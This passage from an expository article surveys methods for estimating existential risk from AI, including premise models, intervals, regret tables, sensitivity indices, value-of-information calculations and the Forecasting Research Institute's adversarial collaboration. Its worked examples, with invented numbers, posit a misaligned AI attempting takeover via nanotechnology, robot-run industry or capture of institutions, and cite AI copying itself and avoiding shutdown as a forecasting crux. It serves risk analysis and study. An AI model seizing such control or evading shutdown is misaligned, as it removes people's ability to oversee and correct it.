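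Those percentages describe simulated results, not people. Like Froolow's simulation, the model draws each premise independently, which may partly explain why half the results in the second graph are below 1% even though the reviewers' median is 9.15%.

Users can also start with Carlsmith's own values and make them more uncertain. As the spread grows, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changes. The article points out that the median rises instead if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several conditions. Suppose humanity survives only if six independent things go right, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of going right. The mean risk is 98.4%, the same as if each had a 50% chance, but the median rises to 99.9%. The same kind of doubt therefore seems to lower the risk under one description and raise it under the other, but only if risk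 is judged by the median.

To allow for errors in the model itself, users can add "outside-view" arguments, which judge a prediction by comparing it with similar cases instead of examining its steps. The article discusses five:

- AI would be like a new species, and more capable species have displaced others.
- Past predictions of human extinction have often been wrong.
- The claim that this century is exceptionally important needs strong evidence, though current growth rates may supply some.
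- Long-range forecasts have a poor record when nobody could test them along the way.
- People have often overestimated how far a new technology would change society.

Users decide how much risk these arguments imply and how much weight to give them. If the six premises give 9.15% and the outside view gives 2%, the average is 7.4% when the premises count three times as heavily. It is 5.6% with equal weights, which participants in a later workshop recommended. This averaging has the same form as Ord and colleagues' correction. Weighting the premises three to one is equivalent to assuming a 75% chance that the model is sound and using the outside view's 2% as the risk if it isn't.

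The weights are easy to change, but little evidence supports any particular choice. An outside-view discount could also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith already had a background sense that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and this may have lowered the probabilities he gave his premises.

### Routes and protections that nobody has listed

The workshop participants found a scenario that Carlsmith's premises fit badly. An AI system might gain power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might hand it power because it appeared trustworthy. Either could happen without the AI first causing a trillion dollars of damage, which the fourth premise requires. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, raises a related objection to Cappelen and colleagues' model. She draws on an article by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes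 decisive risks, in which one abrupt event causes extinction, from accumulative risks, which build up gradually. Vredenburgh argues that including accumulative risks would require a more complicated model.

An analyst can add a missing route once someone has described it, but Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, is concerned with routes that nobody has described. He uses the term "state-space uncertainty" for not knowing whether the list of possibilities is complete. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all category for everything else, but Grossi shows that there is little basis for choosing its probability. Someone who gives each of Cappelen and colleagues' four protections a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% risk of destruction. Adding a catch-all protection with a 50% chance of working halves the risk to 3.1%. If the catch-all instead contained four protections, each with a 50% chance,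 the risk would be 0.39%.

This drop comes from giving 50% to anything unfamiliar. Someone who gives the catch-all as a whole a 50% chance of working can instead give each of its four members about 16%, assuming that they are independent. Learning that there are four would then leave the overall estimate unchanged. Grossi is still right that neither approach has evidence behind it. Dung adds that a catch-all makes a list logically complete but doesn't improve the estimate, because nobody can judge the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Grossi also points out that an unlisted protection might fail for the same reason as a listed one, and nobody could know this in advance.

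Protections that are on the list can be related in ways the analyst overlooks. Grossi suggests that people may well use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing system is aligned. If half of the 50% chance for oversight depends on aligned AI, oversight has only a 25% chance once alignment has failed. The total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of about a third, but it is half.)

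His other category is option uncertainty, which is doubt about what an action will lead to. A failed attempt to ban powerful AI could leave people worse off later if it also ended the research they would need to oversee such systems. Suppose the failed attempt raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 70%, and all the other chances stay at 50%. The risk with an attempted ban is then 8.75%, not 6.25%. That is still lower than the 12.5% risk without any attempt, but the attempt reduces risk by less than in the simple model. Cappelen and colleagues' method can include this effect, because the analyst estimates the chance that oversight fails after a ban has failed. However, the analyst has to notice that trying and abandoning a ban may have different consequences from never trying one.

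### Intervals and sets of probabilities

Some researchers conclude that the evidence doesn't justify any single probability. An analyst can then give an interval instead. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. Unlike a second-order distribution, an interval doesn't make any value inside it more likely than another, so it has no mean.

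Using intervals as inputs quickly widens the range of estimates. If the model that gives 0.2% has between a 5% and 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk is between 1% and 30% if it is, the lowest estimate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.24%. The highest is 0.80 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.2%, about 26 times the lowest.

A set of probabilities keeps information that an interval loses. In the worked example of routes to takeover, the risk is 1.6% if nanotechnology is necessary and 6.2% if any of three independent routes is enough. A policy that halved the risk in either case would lower the interval from 1.6%–6.2% to 0.8%–3.1%. Because the two intervals overlap, someone who saw only their endpoints couldn't be sure the policy helped. Comparing the risk before and after the policy under each model shows that it helps whichever model is right.

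In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues for keeping evidence and ignorance separate. He imagines a six-sided die on which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, "Belief", which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. He calls the upper figure, 4/6, "Plausibility", which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1. The gap between them measures ignorance.

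Lohn proposes describing AI risk with three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is then the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A 25% probability could come from someone who claims to know everything relevant (0.25, 0.75 and 0) or from someone who knows almost nothing (0.001, 0.003 and 0.996). Lohn also considers a study in which a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics gave probabilities that differed by a factor of 250. In principle, both groups could have had the same certainty of catastrophe and differed only in their certainty of no catastrophe and their ignorance.

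A serious weakness of his conversion to a probability is that someone with very slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would get a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes avoids this, but it changes the second 25% in the example to about 50%. The method therefore still requires a judgement about how to treat ignorance.

Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's credence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because they have some evidence for the catastrophe and none against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn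 acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than at estimating probability. He thinks the main benefit of the approach is that it helps people understand and explain the risk.

### Choosing a policy across scenarios

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues proposed for deep uncertainty, compares how policies perform in a range of plausible futures. One measure of performance is regret, which is a policy's loss in a scenario minus the loss from the best available policy in that scenario. The losses in this table are invented and include both the cost of the policy and the expected harm from AI. Regret is in brackets.

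| Policy | No route to takeover works | Only a slow route works, such as robot-run industry | A fast route works, such as nanotechnology | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 0 (0) | 100 (80) | 150 (80) | 80 |
| Monitoring, with power to halt development | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 110 (40) | 40 |
| Long ban | 60 (60) | 65 (45) | 70 (0) | 60 |

Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret. It works well against a slow takeover, because people have time to notice and respond, and it wastes little if there is no danger.

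The analyst can then work out which beliefs would make monitoring the wrong choice. On these numbers, monitoring has the lowest expected loss if there is more than a 20% chance that some route works and less than a 53% chance that a fast one does. Two people who put the chance of a fast route working at 2% and 50% could therefore agree on monitoring, provided both put the chance of some route working above 20%. Someone who put that chance below 11% would do better with unrestricted development.

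The ranking by largest regret depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose someone adds an emergency defence programme with losses of 90, 90 and 20. The lowest loss against a fast route is now 20, so the regret from monitoring in that scenario rises from 40 to 90. The largest regret from a long ban stays at 60, which is now the lowest of the four policies. Adding the programme changes the recommendation from monitoring to a long ban, even though the programme itself isn't the best choice by this rule. For this reason, the range of beliefs that supports a policy is often more informative than its largest regret.

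### Whether anyone can avoid giving a probability

A common objection to intervals is that those reflecting the full uncertainty may be too wide to help anyone decide. Suppose a catastrophe would cause losses of 100 units and a policy that would certainly prevent it costs 5. The policy is worth adopting if the risk is above 5%, but the interval calculated above runs from 0.24% to 6.2%, so it doesn't settle the question. It would support a policy that cost 0.2 units and count against one that cost 10.

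Supporters can reply that the interval is correct to be wide enough to include both answers, because the decision depends on something the evidence hasn't settled. A decision-maker given only a single figure of 1.2% would reject the policy without learning that a defensible change in two guesses reverses the answer. But a decision-maker given the interval still has to choose. If she always acts on the upper end, she will behave exactly like someone who believes the risk is 6.2%, and the most pessimistic defensible assumptions will decide every policy.

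Another objection is that people's choices imply probabilities even when they refuse to state them. A government that rejects the policy costing 5 units acts as though the risk were below 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The *Challenger* engineers also had no large statistical trials, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.

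Refusing to use a single probability can also mean passing up a guaranteed gain. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that molecular nanotechnology is feasible at between 10% and 80%. One bet pays her $15 if it is infeasible and loses her $10 if it is feasible, and another does the reverse. If she accepts only bets with a positive expected payoff at every probability in her range, she rejects both, although together they guarantee her $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them. She might take both if she knew they were offered together, but she would still reject the second if it came unexpectedly after she had rejected the first.

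Most choices reveal only a range of probabilities, which weakens the claim that choices reveal probabilities. In the regret table, for example, choosing monitoring is consistent with both a 2% and a 50% chance of a fast route. A government may also make choices that imply different probabilities, perhaps because different departments made them, and then there is no single belief to reveal. Robust decision making still involves some judgment of probability, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and leaving one out has the same effect on the choice as giving it a probability of zero.

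## Finding which assumptions drive the estimate

Anyone who wants to improve or dispute an estimate of existential risk needs to know which assumptions affect it most. Sensitivity analysis tests this by varying an input or a structural assumption and measuring how much the result changes. There are several methods, which can rank the same assumptions differently.

The invented example of three routes to takeover is small enough to try these methods on. In that example, there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI system tries to take control. If it tries, its chance of success is 8% through nanotechnology (a 10% chance that the technology is available, times an 80% chance that it then works), 12% through robot-run industry and 15% through capture of institutions. The risk of takeover is 6.2% if the routes are independent and any one is enough, and 1.6% if nanotechnology is necessary.

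### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to move one input from a low value to a high one while keeping the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Risk if any route is enough | Risk if nanotechnology is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI tries to take control | 5% to 50% | 1.6% to 15.6% | 0.4% to 4.0% |
| Nanotechnology is available to it | 0% to 20% | 5.0% to 7.4% | 0% to 3.2% |
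| Robot-run industry would work | 0% to 24% | 4.4% to 8.1% | 1.6% throughout |
| Capture of institutions would work | 0% to 30% | 3.8% to 8.7% | 1.6% throughout |

If any one of the three routes is enough on its own, nanotechnology matters least of the four inputs. If nanotechnology is necessary, it matters almost as much as the chance of an attempt, and the other two routes don't matter at all. An analyst who tested only one version of the estimate could conclude that nanotechnology is unimportant or that little else deserves as much study, depending on the version.

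The ranking also depends on the width of each range, and the chance of an attempt ranks first partly because its range is so wide. With a range of 15% to 25%, it would move the any-route risk only from 4.7% to 7.8%, a smaller change than the assumptions about robots or institutions produce. It also helps to report how much the same change in each assumption moves the risk. Ten extra percentage points on the chance of an attempt add 3.1 points to the any-route risk, and ten on the availability of nanotechnology add 1.2.

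Changing one input while keeping the others fixed hides interactions between them. Raising the availability of nanotechnology from 0% to 20% adds 0.6 points to the any-route risk when the chance of an attempt is 5%, 2.4 points when it is 20%, and 6.0 points when it is 50%. Keeping the other inputs fixed can also produce a combination that nobody believes. Because the AI system's ability affects every route, an analyst who raises one input should often raise another.

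### Changing the structure

The analyst can instead keep every input fixed and change how the inputs combine. In the example, the risk is 1.6% if nanotechnology is necessary, and 7.0% if any one route is enough and the routes' successes never overlap. This 5.4-point spread is wider than the spread from any input in the table except the chance of an attempt.

This test covers only the structures the analyst thought to try, and it doesn't show how much credence each deserves. She also has to vary the inputs along with the structure, because the structure determines which inputs matter. One way is to treat the choice of structure as another uncertain input, as she did when she gave a 25% probability to nanotechnology being necessary and got an estimate of 5.1%.

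### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of an input at which a decision changes. The earlier policy costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100, so its break-even risk is 5%, and it is worth adopting if the risk is higher than that.

If any route is enough, the break-even chance of an attempt is 16%. The chance that nanotechnology is available has no break-even value in this case, because even if the technology is impossible, the risk is 5.04%, which is just high enough to make the policy worth adopting. If nanotechnology is necessary, the policy is worth adopting only if that chance exceeds 31%.

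For an analyst unsure about the structure, the break-even credence that nanotechnology is necessary is 27%, and hers is 25%. Her decision therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points, and nobody could judge the credence that precisely. She would not have learned this from the 5.1% alone.

Break-even values don't require a distribution for each input, and they can make it unnecessary to settle some disputes. If any route is enough, the break-even chance of an attempt is 16%, so two people who put the chance at 25% and 60% can both support the policy. But a break-even value doesn't show how likely the input is to fall on either side of it, and it changes when other inputs do. If nanotechnology turned out to be impossible, the break-even chance of an attempt would rise to 20%.

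### Sobol indices

Variance-based methods use a distribution for every input and ask how much of the spread in the results each input accounts for. The usual measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. With Y for the result and X for one input, the first-order index is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, the analyst fixes X, averages the result over all the other inputs, and sees how much that average varies as X changes. She then divides by the total variance. The total-effect index also includes interactions:

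T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if she knew everything except X.

To apply these to the example, suppose the chance of an attempt is 5% with probability two thirds and 50% with probability one third, which keeps its mean at 20%. Each of the other inputs is equally likely to be at the bottom or the top of its range in the earlier table, and all of them are independent. The total-effect indices are:

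| Input | Any route is enough | Nanotechnology is necessary | 25% credence that it is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 84% | 69% | 77% |
| Availability of nanotechnology | 5% | 65% | 7% |
| Robot-run industry | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Capture of institutions | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| Whether nanotechnology is necessary | – | – | 22% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both. In the last column, whether nanotechnology is necessary accounts for about three times as much of the variance as whether it is available. On these numbers, people who debate AI risk by asking whether nanobots are possible are focusing on the less important question.

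However, the structural question has a first-order index of only 7% in the last column, because most of its effect depends on the other inputs. For example, which routes would work hardly matters if no AI system ever tries to take control.

The few combinations of inputs that give a high risk dominate the variance, because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. An input that moved the risk between 0.01% and 1% would therefore look unimportant beside one that moved it between 5% and 15%, even though the first input changed the risk by a factor of 100. The standard variance-based indices also assume that the inputs are independent.

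### Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions. The analyst draws the distribution of the result, draws it again as it would look if she knew the value of X, and measures the area between the two curves. Delta is half that area, averaged over the possible values of X:

δ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the result and f(y | X) is its density given X. Delta is zero if the result is independent of X, and it can't exceed one.

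Suppose an input has two equally likely values. Under one, the risk is 5%; under the other, it is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. The mean is 5% either way, so the input's first-order Sobol index is zero. But its delta is 0.5, because learning the input's value would show whether the risk is 5% or still uncertain. Unlike Sobol indices, delta also stays the same if the analyst measures risk on a logarithmic scale. However, it doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk, or which other inputs it interacts with.

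Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated delta for nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does, to get the expected annual damage in dollars. Murray and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations for three levels of AI: no AI help for attackers, the best systems at the time, and a system that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

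All four factors contributed to the spread in the results to a similar degree, so better data on just one of them would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

They also asked how much each factor contributed to the increase in damage from AI. This is a separate question, because a factor can drive an increase without adding much uncertainty if experts know its size well. They used Shapley values, which divide a total among the factors that jointly produced it. In a model that only multiplies its factors, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made each attempt one and a half times as likely to succeed, damage would triple, and the attackers would account for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase. Again, no single factor contributed the most in all nine models, though the number of attempts per attacker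 was never the largest contributor.

The delta result is less secure than it may seem, because human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models playing the part of experts. On the ransomware scenario, the language models agreed with one another more than the nine human experts did, and their estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates also varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The four factors might have looked less equal if humans had estimated all nine scenarios.

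In two scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models, which sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, cutting off the high values that had kept the average up. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models also leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, so an index calculated from them can't show how much that response matters.

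### The value of information for a decision

An input can account for much of the uncertainty in an estimate without affecting what anyone should do. The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision would reduce the expected loss, as with the earlier study of whether an AI system could build nanotechnology.

With 25% credence that nanotechnology is necessary, her risk estimate is just above 5%, so she adopts the policy and loses 5 units. Suppose a study could tell her for certain whether nanotechnology is necessary. If it is, which has a 25% chance, she would drop the policy and have an expected loss of 1.6. Otherwise she would keep the policy and lose 5. Her expected loss with the study would be 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.15, so the study is worth up to 0.85 units.

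| What a perfect study would reveal | Her risk estimate afterwards | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chance of an attempt is 5% or 50% | 1.3% or 12.7% | 2.5 units |
| Whether nanotechnology is necessary | 1.6% or 6.2% | 0.85 units |
| Whether the availability of nanotechnology is 0% or 20% | 3.8% or 6.4% | 0.6 units |

The study of availability is useful only because she doesn't know which structure is right. If she knew that any route was enough, she would put the risk above 5% and adopt the policy whatever the study found. If she knew that nanotechnology was necessary, she would put the risk below 5% regardless of the study and would not adopt the policy.

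These figures are upper limits, because real studies are rarely conclusive. They also apply only to one policy at one price. If the policy cost 1 unit, she would adopt it whatever any of these studies found, so none would be worth paying for.

### The value of information for a belief

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same term for something else: how far an answer would change someone's beliefs on average, whether or not a decision depends on it. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "crux", an earlier event that might change the forecaster's mind about U. The value is:

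VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much better the new probability, q, would predict the outcome than the old one, p, if q is right.

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if they can and fall to 15.7% if they can't. The value of this crux is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. The maximum for any question is 0.217, which is the value of finding out whether the catastrophe happens, so this crux provides about 2% of the maximum.

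A shocking event has little value by this measure if the forecaster thinks it very unlikely. The formula also limits how much a confident person can expect to learn. The maximum for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is about a seventieth of the maximum for someone who puts it at 25%. If the person at 0.1% saw more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their current estimate would have to be higher than 0.1%.

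### The adversarial collaboration

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used this measure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* to look for the sources of a very large disagreement. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

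Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each person summarized the other's view. Together with the organizers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

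| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The two groups hardly persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

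The definition of the outcome explains some of the gap between the two groups. The project counted only extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent rule by AI over a large and productive human population would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that leave people alive. When the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and the loss of half the population, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

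The cruxes that mattered to one group mostly did not matter to the other. The table gives each question's median value as a share of the maximum for each forecaster.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
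| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology capable of human extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The concerned group's main cruxes were largely about alignment. The sceptics' main cruxes were about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power, for example by interfering in an election or behaving in ways that made their developers shut them down. Each group's top crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, but this doesn't identify the evidence that would change their minds.

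The exact order of the questions is uncertain because each group had only 11 people. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants to test the rankings, the sceptics' top question beat each of the others only about 75% of the time. The order also depends on the scale. They ranked the questions by median value in absolute terms, which puts lethal technologies second for the sceptics, but the finding about AI copying itself comes second if the questions are ranked by share of the maximum. The forecasts date from 2023, and participants might give different answers now.

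### Why one group's evidence may not move the other

One reason is that the evidence may concern something that matters in only one group's model. If superforecasters came to expect a technology capable of causing extinction, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.75%, compared with 0.19% if they did not. The median concerned participant would stay at 25% in both cases. (No individual sceptic could consistently hold 0.75% and 0.19% along with the group's overall median of 0.1%, but medians taken across different people can have this pattern.)

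We would expect this if the sceptics thought extinction depended on a technology that doesn't exist yet, while the concerned group thought an advanced AI system would find a way with or without it. The two versions of the three-route example differ in the same way. But the concerned participants may also have thought that a panel's opinion would tell them little about the technology.

The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests putting your own probabilities into another person's decomposition, but notes that people who disagree often start from different views of the world. A sceptic could fill in every probability in a model about alignment and still think it omits the main obstacle, the difficulty of killing everyone.

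People can also agree that an event matters but disagree about what it means. Some concerned participants said they would be more worried if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, because dangerous AI would be closer. Others would be less worried, because the finding would show that the evaluations worked in time.

That question was still the best one for reducing disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, at 22.9%:

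| | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 points now. It would grow to about 30 if the finding happened and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. Using a compromise probability of 22% for the finding, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than today. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, which doesn't quite follow from their inputs.)

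Even that small reduction depends on the compromise. Blake's estimate barely moves either way, so almost all the change comes from Yael. If the finding has the 31.5% probability she gives it, her expected estimate after learning the answer is the same 22.9% she holds now, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 percentage points. The two would converge on average only if the finding is less likely than she thinks. The question therefore largely tests whether Yael is right about the next few years.

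Another limit is that the cruxes cover only events up to 2030. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Someone who expects that change to take four centuries can accept almost anything that happens by 2030 without revising their view much.

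The questions might have more effect together than separately. If evaluators find AI systems copying themselves, it is also more likely that an AI system will write and release a better AI system without permission. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask how participants would respond to several such events at once, and lists this as future work.

### Conditional trees

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. Each interviewee named events, often for several dates before 2100, that would change their estimate of the risk, and said by how much. The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network that leads from early signs to a final outcome. Here the outcome was a fall in the world population below 5,000 by 2100, with AI as a direct cause.

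The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews and gave them to eight superforecasters. They compared 13 of these with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison slightly favors the interview questions, because the forecasting sites had not chosen theirs to be informative about extinction.

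The most informative question, at 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. Another, at 1.4%, was whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible. As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, and experts gave more weight to alignment. McCaslin and colleagues call this difference weak evidence because the samples were small. The experts were also mostly worried about AI and the superforecasters mostly sceptical, so the difference could reflect their existing views rather than their expertise.

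Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with the question about the final outcome. For each of the four, forecasters can also give a "conditional pair", the probability of the final outcome if the earlier event happens and if it doesn't. Forecasters outside the original study can use these two probabilities and the probability of the earlier event to calculate each question's value of information and see which questions matter to their own forecasts.

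## How an estimate should be reported

Two analysts can both report a 5% risk while disagreeing about most of the assumptions behind it, and readers can't predict from those figures alone how each analyst would revise the estimate given new evidence. In the three-route example, the analyst who gives 25% credence to nanotechnology being necessary gets 5.1%. A second analyst, who thinks nanotechnology is irrelevant, counts only robot-run industry and the capture of institutions, and gets 0.20 × (1 − 0.88 × 0.85) = 5.0%. If molecular nanotechnology were proved impossible, the first analyst would lower her estimate to 3.8% and the second would not change his.

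Readers can check an estimate only if they can repeat the calculation, replace the parts they disagree with and see how the result changes.

### What to include, and why

A report should begin with the outcome, the date and any conditions, because these can matter more than anything else in it. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.12% to 30% when the question covered a wider outcome and a longer period. If an estimate assumes that advanced AI arrives, readers need to know that so they can multiply the estimate by their own probability of arrival.

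Each variable needs a definition that would lead two people to the same verdict on the same facts. "Nanotechnology is feasible" fails this test, since titotal gave 0% to 10% for a diamondoid nanofactory and about 95% when any material would do. Concrete examples help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives examples of its five levels of severity in ten categories of harm. At the lowest level, "negligible", a physical harm is at most a minor injury, a financial loss is under $10,000, and damage to infrastructure is at most something like a brief local power cut. Two raters can still disagree about a borderline case, but they are less likely to use the same word for very different harms.

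A report should give the source of each value so that readers can check whether the inputs are as independent as they look. The bowtie preprint on loss of control lists its sources, so readers can see that several of its inputs rest on the same figure from Carlsmith. The report should also make clear whether each value comes from data, a person's judgement or a language model. Jackson and colleagues point out that using language models to estimate the risks of AI is circular, because the estimator has the same design as the systems being assessed.

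Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and others developed for models used in policy, extends this scrutiny to the whole process that produced the number, including who commissioned the model, which assumptions were left unstated, and whether the modellers understated or overstated the uncertainty. The method carries over easily to AI, where many of the people who publish estimates work for AI developers or for organizations that campaign about the risk.

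The structure and the assumed dependence deserve as much space as the values. Health economists use models to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. In 2012 a joint task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making, advised these modellers to test their structural assumptions and, where possible, turn them into parameters. It warned that structural uncertainty can matter at least as much as uncertainty about values. The 25% credence that nanotechnology is necessary is a parameter of this kind. But health economists can often compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients, and nobody can do that for an existential catastrophe.

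A probability also needs a separate statement of how good the evidence for it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports the two separately. Its likelihood terms refer to ranges of probability: "likely" means at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", depend on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. Readers can then distinguish a 5% risk based on decades of records from a 5% risk based on one person's guess.

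The IPCC's confidence scale treats agreement as a sign of good evidence. This works less well for AI risk, where estimates often draw on the same few arguments and surveys. Anyone reporting that experts or models agree should therefore also say what their estimates have in common.

The sensitivity results show readers which disagreements most affect the estimate. An allowance for unlisted routes to catastrophe and unlisted protections shows whether the figure is meant to cover everything or only the scenarios in the model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk models are in effect lower bounds, because they include only a fraction of the possible scenarios. They say the field needs research on methods for telling whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central value or an upper bound.

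Finally, the report needs a date and a record of changes. Carlsmith's 2022 revision lacks such a record, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

### The 5% written out in full

The tables below restate the 5% estimate from the three-route example. The values are still invented, as are the definitions and date added here. The percentages in the last column show how the 5.1% would change if the variable took the lowest or highest value in its range.

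| Variable | What counts | Value (range) | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Someone with full access to an AI system's records would find that it had acted on a plan to take lasting control over people, against its developers' intentions | 20% (5% to 50%) | 1.3% to 12.7% |
| Nanotechnology is available | The system can obtain designed machines that place atoms or molecules precisely and build copies of themselves from common materials; altered bacteria don't count | 10% (0% to 20%) | 3.8% to 6.4% |
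| Nanotechnology works, if available | The system could use these machines to take control that people can't reverse | 80% (50% to 100%) | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Robot-run industry works | Robots could keep power stations, mines and chip factories going without human workers, and the system could use them to take such control | 12% (0% to 24%) | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Capture of institutions works | The system could control enough governments and armed forces that no remaining group of people could remove it | 15% (0% to 30%) | 3.3% to 6.9% |
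| Nanotechnology is necessary | No attempt could succeed without it | 25% (0% to 100%) | 6.2% to 1.6% |

The rest of the report covers what doesn't belong to any one variable.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | About 5% from the listed routes, or about 6% with an allowance for unlisted ones |
| Outcome and date | By the end of 2070, an AI system has taken control that people can't reverse, or has caused human extinction in trying to |
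| Left out | Catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI, and gradual loss of control without any plan by an AI system |
| Conditions | No worldwide ban on advanced AI. The 20% for an attempt already includes the chance that no capable system exists by 2070 |
| Role of nanotechnology | Necessary: 25% credence. One of three sufficient routes: 75%. Irrelevant: 0% |
| Source of the values | One analyst's judgement |
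| Confidence | Very low, because no data support any of the values |
| Structure | If nanotechnology is necessary, multiply the first three variables. Otherwise, multiply the chance of an attempt by the chance that at least one route works |
| Dependence | The routes are independent once an attempt happens |
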